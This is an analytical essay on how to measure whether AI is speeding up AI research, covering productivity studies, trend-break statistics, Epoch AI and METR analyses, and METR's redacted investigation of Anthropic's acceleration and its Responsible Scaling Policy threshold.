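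Some readers replied that individual gains are weak evidence of how much a company with bottlenecks speeds up. If AI quadruples the speed of the slowest step, the company moves only as fast as the next slowest, even if most employees feel four times as productive. Others answered that a company would move people and money to the new bottleneck. Greenblatt accepts that bottlenecks matter but doubts that they are the main reason the company's gain is smaller than the poll suggests. Anthropic later published more details of the poll and said that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than 4, though it still found the overall claim plausible. Cunningham and colleagues say 4 is very likely an overestimate.

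The number of chips also keeps growing, which makes it easy to misjudge how much of any acceleration is due to AI. In an example from Kwa, computation for experiments grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches a factor of 3.5. With Greenblatt's exponents, research on better methods would be 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Without the AI uplift it would still be about 2.5 times as fast, so AI would only double the speed.

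### Where the gains disappear in ordinary software

The formulas predict that gains shrink between a task and the finished product, and good evidence from outside AI laboratories now supports this. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI without the study recording it. The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of what they would have produced without these tools.

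| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort required at the next. This is below the lowest value that Kwa finds plausible for research, though the two figures describe different work. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

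Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect a busy period that would have come anyway. A busy period is harder to credit for the shrinking gains, because the same developers produced all six figures. This pattern is strong evidence that lines of code are a poor guide to final output. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shrank in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, its final output would be only about 1.2 times as high.

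That figure is a poor estimate for an AI laboratory, because the number of releases doesn't measure a laboratory's output. Developers can put twice as many features into each release, and a single faster kernel can be worth more to a laboratory than a hundred small changes. Experimental code also needs no customers and often little review. Computers can score some research results, which removes much of the human checking that slows ordinary software development. These differences suggest that a laboratory would lose less of its gain to human review.

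AI research could lose more of its gain to a shortage of chips than other software development would. A programmer can test a phone app on a laptop, but a team with a promising training method has to wait for a cluster. Laboratories could find where their gains disappear by counting the experiments each team prepares, the experiments it runs, and the changes that enter a full training run. If agents tripled the number of experiments prepared but the number run stayed the same, the laboratory would gain more from buying chips than from starting more agents.

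## Inferring AI's effect from a change in the pace of progress

Using a researcher's uplift to estimate how much AI speeds up progress requires assumptions about chips, code and review that are hard to check. An investigator can avoid most of them by starting from the models' rate of improvement. If a laboratory's models improved at a steady rate for years, and then improved faster once the staff had capable agents, the extra improvement may be due to AI. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series.

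### Fitting the old trend

Suppose the score of a laboratory's best model on a capability index rose 10 points a year until January 2025, when it reached 130 and the staff got their first useful agents. At that rate, the best model would score 145 in July 2026. It actually scores 157, and under this design the 12 extra points are taken as the effect of the agents.

The usual regression allows for two kinds of change:

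score = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − t₀) + error

Here t is the date in years, t₀ is the date of the interruption, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the yearly rate of progress before the interruption, c is a one-off jump at the interruption, and d is the change in the yearly rate, so the acceleration is (b + d)/b.

The 12 extra points could come from a jump of 12 points with no change in rate, or from a rate of 18 points a year with no jump. By July 2027 the laboratory would have reached 167 in the first case and 175 in the second. In July 2026 an analyst may have only a few noisy scores to tell the two cases apart, and an analyst who leaves the jump out of the regression will mistake it for a faster rate.

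The coefficient d measures AI's effect only if the old straight line would have continued without AI. This condition fails if progress was already gradually speeding up. Suppose the yearly gains were 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 points, and nothing special happened in any year. An analyst who splits the six years in the middle will find an average gain of 10 points before and 16 after, an apparent 1.6-fold acceleration. Any other split would also show a faster rate afterwards.

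The date of the interruption has to come from outside the scores, such as the day the agents became available, because an analyst who searches for the sharpest bend will find one even in noise. The date also has to allow for delay. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that better methods take three to six months to show up in pretraining. dprkay also suspects that such indexes tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which could hide a change in pace. If staff already used AI before t₀, that help is part of the old trend, so d covers only what came later.

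### What else could bend the line

Chips, staff and data all grew during these years, but growth at a constant rate can't change the pace of progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year and accounts for 5 of the laboratory's 10 points a year. It will keep adding 5 points a year while its growth stays fourfold. If it starts growing eightfold, it will add 7.5 points, because ln 8 / ln 4 is 1.5, and the total will rise to 12.5. For compute alone to double the pace, it would have to grow 64-fold a year. The investigator therefore needs to know whether each input began to grow faster than before.

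| Rival explanation | What it predicts that AI help does not |
|---|---|
| More computation | The compute needed for a given score falls no faster than before |
| More staff | Output per researcher stays flat, and the teams that hired most speed up most, whatever tools they use |
| New data | Gains cluster in the skills for which the company bought data |
| Reasoning models | Each laboratory speeds up when it adopts the method, even if its staff have no useful agents |
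| One unusually large training run | Scores jump once and then rise at the old rate |
| Benchmark tuning | Scores rise on familiar tests but not on new or private ones |

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations soon after a jump in progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Todd also noted that AI help would have had to triple the pace of progress to explain the jump, far more than the roughly 1.2-fold speed-up that follows from Greenblatt's estimate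 of researchers' gains. He did not rule out any explanation, and a single model was unlikely to provide enough evidence to settle the question.

New data is a serious rival explanation for faster progress because companies have spent so much on it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models practice skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who credits much of the improvement on benchmarks to billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts for questions and worked answers. Gains from new data should be largest in the skills companies paid for, while a better training method would more often improve performance broadly.

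Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A company can expand that part of training very quickly while it is small. If it uses 1% of training compute, two tenfold increases would bring it to 100%, and after that it could grow only as fast as total training compute. For a similar reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027 on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. AI's help with research, by contrast, should grow as the models improve, unless it meets bottlenecks of its own.

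Benchmark tuning is easier to detect with a measure that companies have less reason to target. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking the pace of progress through its pretrained models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, and published how it had improved over time (Zvi, *AI #196*). But a company could double its progress in reinforcement learning without changing the perplexity of its pretrained models.

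Controlling for compute, staff and data spending in the regression works poorly with only a dozen or so models, because these inputs rise together and many ways of dividing the credit fit the data equally well. AI may also speed up progress by helping to produce some of these inputs. If agents write half of the new practice environments, for example, controlling for new environments removes part of AI's effect. Records of who or what produced each input are therefore more useful than a more elaborate regression.

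### Epoch AI's test of four measures

An investigator has to establish that progress sped up before asking why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write working code under tight limits.

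The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are values chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change between the two types |
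| Line with a possible bend | One line, or two that meet | Can change once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + s)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(T − t) | Becomes infinite at date T |

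A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even if the extra flexibility only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. For the capabilities index, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the following six months. They then repeated the test, adding one model at a time to the fitting data until they reached the end of the series. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error.

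They also prepared the data in four ways, for example using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. In one version, they drew a line between successive records and scored the curves day by day, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster. The conclusions held in all four versions.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For each measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the study can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. The study used an approximate method to decide which curves were nearly as good, checking whether leaving out a few observations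 would change which curve predicted best.

There is strong evidence that progress accelerated on these measures, but weaker evidence linking the acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that companies began to use more reinforcement learning, and more compute to run each model, in the same few months as models began to reason in writing. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes. The three accelerating measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained hardest. Progress on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line. Companies have not targeted that setting, so the acceleration may have been narrow. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show an acceleration.

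### The faster pace began too early

The timing of the speedup is clearer evidence about AI's contribution than the shape of the curve. The best score on the capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in mid or late 2024, and any research that produced the faster rise was done earlier. AI tools gave researchers little help at that time. Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025, and in METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

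People who remember any benefit from those months say it was small. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, after the index had begun to rise faster. By Greenblatt's formula, the same gain for every researcher would speed up overall progress by about 10%. Neither group worked mainly at the leading laboratories, whose staff get new models early, but getting models a few months earlier would not turn a 10% speedup into a doubling.

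AI assistance to researchers therefore can't be what started the acceleration of 2024. Earlier models may have contributed by writing and grading training data, but that is separate from helping with research. The timing also doesn't rule out that AI assistance has sustained the faster pace since then. If the gains from reinforcement learning began to fade in 2026 just as agents became useful, the pace could have stayed the same even though its main cause changed.

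### Laboratories as comparison groups

A comparison group can remove the influence of anything that affects everyone. Suppose one laboratory adopts agents and goes from 10 points a year to 20. Another has no agents and goes from 10 to 14 over the same period, because better chips reached both. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two changes:

(20 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 6 points a year

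This comparison assumes that both laboratories would have gained the same 4 points without agents. It also requires a laboratory that doesn't use agents, and all the leading companies use them. If AI adds 6 points a year at one company and 5 at its rival, the comparison will show an effect of only 1 point. Rivals also copy one another's published methods, so a discovery by one company's agents can raise the other's scores. A university group that avoids agents would provide a laboratory without them, but it has so few chips that its progress may have little in common with a frontier company's.

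Comparing laboratories is still useful for testing other explanations. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer broke the capabilities index down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The two companies appear to have sped up once each, more than a year apart.

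The 2024 episode works as a placebo test, which applies a method to a case where the supposed cause was absent. An analyst who used Anthropic as the comparison group for OpenAI in 2024 would have found a large effect specific to OpenAI, though agents could not have produced it then. A laboratory can evidently double its pace for other reasons. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. nostalgebraist asks whether this is simply the benefit of reasoning models reaching Anthropic late.

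Useful agents and large-scale reinforcement learning could both have reached Anthropic in late 2025, so the date of a change in its pace doesn't by itself show which one caused it. OpenAI's record is more informative, because its staff also had strong agents by then, yet nostalgebraist describes its progress since 2024 as roughly a straight line. If agents alone could double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI's pace should have risen again. It might not have if Anthropic's agents were much better, or if OpenAI's earlier gains were fading at the same time. The scores are also sparse and noisy, so a modest second rise could be hard to see.

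Comparing periods within one laboratory gives a closer match, because the people and the codebase stay much the same. If agents speed up research and one team began to rely on them six months before another, its rate of adopted improvements should rise about six months earlier. But managers rarely choose the first team at random, and may give the agents to the team with the most promising work.

### Discovery rates in three fields

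Fields can also be compared with each other, since AI has helped some more than others. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect and analyse public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, looking for a change around January 2026. METR's staff audited the data but expected some mistakes to remain.

The clearest rise was in newly disclosed vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use. The yearly multiple in the table assumes each project's 2026 rate continues to December. The last column counts flaws whose public record credits an AI system or, in some cases, someone at an AI security company.

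| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly multiple | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 | 1.3% |

A jump this large and sudden is hard to explain without AI, but its size doesn't show how many flaws AI found. Even without the flaws credited to AI, cURL's disclosures would be at almost five times the 2025 rate, though some finders may not have mentioned using AI. METR suggests that fear of AI-equipped attackers may have led people to spend more on traditional searches, in which case AI caused some of the rise without finding those flaws. Disclosures of the most serious flaws generally rose less. The number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared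 with the previous six months, while all disclosures rose by 45%, though attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

Mathematics showed some acceleration. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value. The rate at which people solve problems from existing lists is a better measure, because nobody can inflate it by choosing easy questions. Three problems or parts of problems from the lists METR checked were solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR calls this weak evidence because the lists are short and solutions are rare. The rate of solutions also rose for the much longer list of Paul Erdős's problems, but the solution dates are unreliable, and the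 rate had already increased in 2024 for unknown reasons.

Optimisation, the closest of the three fields to AI development, showed no dramatic acceleration in the seven series METR examined. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year from software improvements between 2013 and 2026, with no sign of speeding up. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI received credit for five improvements, a fairly small share of the total progress. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, an unremarkable step by that contest's standards.

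The optimisation results weaken the idea that agents speed up every kind of technical search. They are poor evidence about AI companies, which can spend far more on agents than the volunteers in a public contest and have good reasons to keep their discoveries secret. METR thinks it plausible that the companies are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate without disclosing them. It also offers other explanations for the differences between fields, including the quality of the records and how well AI suits each kind of problem. Comparing the fields properly would require knowing how much each spent on AI, because a field where agents were cheap and progress did not accelerate would be a counterexample, while one that hardly used agents would be a control.

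### Naam's case against an increasing pace

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that AI was helping to improve itself but that there was no sign of runaway progress. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the period. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would have given about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and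 41 times for Google, based on newer data from both companies. The task length measured at OpenAI had grown since June, but much more slowly than the extrapolations.

These records are a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as a substitute for research. They are a flawed measure of pace, though, because staff choose the tasks. When a better model arrives, researchers may give it vaguer and harder work that would take a person the same 15 minutes, so the success rate can stay flat while the model improves. The records also count a task against the model if it needed even one light correction.

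Naam's view can be reconciled with Epoch AI's result, because the pace could have doubled in 2024 and stayed roughly constant across the industry since then. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of it cost more in research spending.

A constant pace of progress can hide AI's contribution if improvements are getting harder to find. Naam himself argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current rate. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 16 points a year both before and after it adopts agents, but without agents the rate would have fallen to 12 because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The interrupted time series would show no effect, even though the agents had made progress a third faster than it would have been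 without them. A straight line is therefore good evidence against an explosion but much weaker evidence that AI contributes little. To measure the contribution, an investigator would have to estimate how far the pace would have fallen without agents, using records of how much effort each improvement took before the laboratory adopted them.

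## METR's investigation of Anthropic

AI companies rarely share records of how much effort each improvement took. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied some of Anthropic's records, along with scores for the company's unreleased models. In its 5 November report, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders can check part of the first estimate but very little of the second, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

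### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time over the eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received. The table matches the main items with questions they could help answer.

| What Anthropic provided | What it could help to establish |
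|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them | Whether progress sped up, and whether higher spending on the tests explains the higher scores |
| The efficiency and strength of models in pretraining and reinforcement learning over time | Whether better methods produced the gains |
| Training compute in each area | Whether compute began to grow faster |
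| Headcount, and records crediting progress to particular staff | Whether new hires explain the speed-up |
| Surveys by team, amounts of code and spending on agents | How heavily staff relied on AI and how much they thought it helped |
| Documents about research that agents did alone | How much AI contributes without direction |

The surveys by team and the records crediting progress to particular people could in principle be used to compare teams that began relying on AI early with teams that began late.

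METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand, excluding especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For those models, METR had to rely largely on scores that Anthropic supplied.

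Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes they know as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from many mistakes, but they had a stake in the answer and shaped part of the evidence.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it is hard to say whether a high or low estimate of its speedup would have suited the company better. A high estimate may appeal to investors, but it also strengthens the case for making the company slow down.

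METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

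That is a fair reason, since a list of the methods that had worked best would be especially useful to a rival. But METR's word is then the main evidence for several important conclusions. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, in a passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### How much faster the models improved

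METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

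METR gives several other figures for the acceleration, and they are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | The main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The spread of results from alternative ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.4 | The result when the analysis includes models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given all the evidence |

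The confidence interval covers random error within one analysis, but not the possibility that a different analysis would have been better. At 1.1, the bottom of the spread, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The best range to quote is 1.3 to 3, which is METR's judgement of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks than it did between March 2024 and October 2025. That judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. The METR staff who worked on the project disagreed, but most settled on about two.

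The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on models that the public cannot test. They raise it from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic gave in an earlier system card. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which METR knew by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that the last finished training in September or October. In Zvi's view, the internal models rule out the possibility that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. If Mythos Preview had been a lucky one-off, later models should have returned to the old pace. He notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump.

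Adding internal models to a public series can make progress appear to accelerate if the models are dated inconsistently, because a company may release a model months after it finishes training. Suppose a laboratory finishes one model every September, gains 10 points each time and releases each model the following January. An analyst who dates last year's model by its release and this year's by the end of its training will find a gain of 10 points in eight months, or 15 points a year, which is 1.5 times the laboratory's constant pace. METR knew when the internal models had finished training, so it could avoid this error by dating every model in the same way, but outsiders who add the internal models to a public list may not be able to do so.

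The estimate of 1.4 is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic's pace really doubled. It lies below the confidence interval, so random error in the scores is unlikely to explain the difference. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

On the first reading, part of the apparent acceleration is not real. If Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the past year and 10 points a year before that, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 13.5 points a year, the factor is only 1.4. On the second reading, benchmark tuning has inflated the rivals' scores, and the figure from Anthropic's own models is the better estimate.

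Both readings can be tested without Anthropic revealing how it trains its models. If the old figures were too low, Anthropic's older models should beat their recorded scores when the benchmarks are rerun under today's conditions. If rivals tune their models for familiar benchmarks more than Anthropic does, Anthropic's models should rank higher on new, private tests than on those benchmarks.

METR also accepts that it may have given too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. This resembles nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic benefited late from reasoning models. A company that is catching up can double its pace without moving faster than its rivals have for some time. The 1.9 figure would then be a poor guide to the rest of the industry, even though it was right about Anthropic.

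All these estimates concern work that is easy to grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's caveat that the acceleration may be confined to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can score, and may not extend to "messy" ones. Making a kernel faster is well specified, while deciding which of six research projects to abandon is messy because there is no known right answer to grade against. Since companies train hardest on tasks with a reliable score, an index built from such tasks could well rise faster than the models' usefulness in the rest of research. But METR also saw signs that growth in AECI has at times understated growth in the models' real-world capabilities.

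### What 80% means

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. This is a much smaller claim than saying that AI is responsible for 80% of progress.

Let the old rate be 1 and the current rate 1.9. If the causes of the speed-up simply add together, the calculation is:

- extra progress: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
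- extra progress due to AI: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- rate without AI's part: 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18
- AI's share of current progress: 0.72 / 1.9 ≈ 38%

On this reading, AI accounts for a little over a third of Anthropic's current progress. The models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and would still be improving 1.18 times as fast without AI. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9/1.18), so METR's figures do not imply that AI alone has doubled the pace.

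The causes may instead multiply. If a better training method makes every experiment more useful and AI lets staff run more experiments, each cause increases the benefit of the other. The natural way to divide the credit is then on a logarithmic scale. AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14. Removing AI would leave a rate of 1.14, so AI accounts for 1 − 1/1.67, or 40%, of current progress.

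The choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters little here. The size of the acceleration matters much more, as the next table shows for an AI share of 80%.

| Acceleration | Rate without AI, adding | AI's share of progress, adding | Rate without AI, multiplying | AI's share of progress, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 1.05 | 19% |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 23% | 1.07 | 24% |
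| 1.9 | 1.18 | 38% | 1.14 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 53% | 1.25 | 58% |

METR is also more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than that it caused 80% of it. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 and the contributions of different causes add together, AI would be responsible for 24% of current progress if it caused half of the acceleration, and 47% if it caused all of it.

Every row of the table uses an attribution of 80%, but the right figure might differ if the acceleration is smaller. Suppose AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. Without AI, the rate would be about 0.88 times the old rate (1.4/1.6). This could happen if ideas were becoming harder to find. AI would be responsible for all of the acceleration and for preventing a slowdown, so its attributable share would exceed 100%. A low estimate of the acceleration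 therefore doesn't necessarily imply a low estimate of AI's contribution.

The old rate already included some help from AI. METR's reference period runs to October 2025, eight months after Claude Code appeared, so the 0.72 covers only AI help beyond what staff had then. Suppose AI made progress 10% faster during the reference period, which is what Greenblatt's formula gives for the modest gains that technical workers remembered from March 2025. Without any AI, the old rate would have been about 0.91 and the current one 0.91 + 0.18, or 1.09. AI in general would then account for about 43% of current progress instead of 38%.

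### Testing the attribution

METR had the internal figures to check whether faster growth in training compute caused the acceleration, and is confident that it did not. That removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause, but more chips for experiments, new staff, better data or a shift towards reinforcement learning could also have raised the pace. METR says it may have given too little weight to non-AI factors in Anthropic's research. Readers cannot check why METR credits AI with most of the remaining acceleration because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

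METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the pace picked up in late 2025, and that AI's role has grown since, which complicates the attribution. Suppose the other causes at first supplied half of the extra 0.9, or 0.45. If they now supply a fifth of it, their contribution has fallen to 0.18 and AI's has risen from 0.45 to 0.72. The other causes must have weakened in this example, because if they still added 0.45 and that were a fifth of the acceleration, the current rate would be 3.25, above the top of METR's range.

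The boost from expanding reinforcement learning can't last, so it plausibly faded. But this explanation is more complicated than one in which a single cause operated throughout, because it requires one boost to have faded at about the time another arrived. Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning could show whether that happened, and METR had such data. Readers of the public version have to trust that METR looked for the fading and found it.

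METR says its interviews and the staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Cotra finds a closer match between a doubling and what staff report. She starts from the four- to ninefold speed-up of labour needed to double overall progress, then raises it to about tenfold to allow for the easy discoveries that Anthropic has used up during months of faster work. This is near the 12-fold gain that staff report in informal polls.

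Her match is weaker support than it appears, because she calculated her figure of ten by assuming that AI had doubled progress. The doubling and the polls are consistent with each other, but both could be too high. METR's own attribution requires a smaller contribution from AI. To make progress 1.6 times as fast, AI would have to raise researchers' output about 3.3-fold by Greenblatt's formula, or about fivefold if methods account for half of progress and labour has an exponent of one half, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

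Two estimates that don't rely on staff's impressions of their own speed are lower than METR's attribution requires. Kwa's central estimate, inferred from the amount of code Anthropic merged up to the second quarter of 2026, was 2.5, and Greenblatt's rough guess for Claude Mythos Preview was 1.55. However, Anthropic's staff have had several better models since then. A three- to fivefold gain by October would be large but believable, even to someone who doesn't accept the 12-fold figure.

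METR's change of mind is further evidence. Before the investigation, its team would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Improvements get harder to find and much of progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to cause one. Zvi says that Greenblatt, too, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who reach a conclusion they did not expect have probably seen something substantial, but they may have misread it. METR describes both its own staff and Anthropic's as very unsure how to combine the evidence.

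Another team could test METR's reading without the evidence being made public. Anthropic could show the same unredacted material to a team that had not heard METR's answer, and ask it to estimate the acceleration and AI's share. A second estimate of about 80% would suggest that METR's figure reflects the evidence, while an estimate of 30% would suggest that it depends more on METR's judgment. Zvi goes further and proposes that Congress subpoena the full report.

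### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models improve, includes a rule for deciding when AI has sped up research dangerously. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the fastest sustained earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI, so that two years of progress happen in one. According to Cotra, under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes such a doubling or expects one.

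According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". When METR worked through the private version's figures, one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought that describing this as about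 two would have informed readers better than describing it as below two.

METR was right about this. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's later estimate from AECI has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An honest summary of the private version would have been that the company might or might not have reached the threshold, but the public learned only that it had not.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR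 had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

The August denial and the threshold also involve different comparisons, so Anthropic could deny that AI had doubled its research and still be at the threshold. The denial, in Benzinga's account, is about how research compares with what it would be without AI. The threshold depends on how overall progress compares with an earlier rate, and on what caused the change. A laboratory that used to gain 10 points a year, now gains 19 and would gain 11.8 without AI, as on the additive reading of METR's figures, is close to the threshold although AI has made it only 1.6 times as fast. A laboratory that went from 10 points to 16, but would gain only 8 without AI, is well short of the threshold although AI has doubled its pace.

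By November, Anthropic had clearly moved away from its August denial. In the week of METR's report, it stated in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The phrase commits Anthropic to very little, because companies use such filings to warn investors of anything that might go wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

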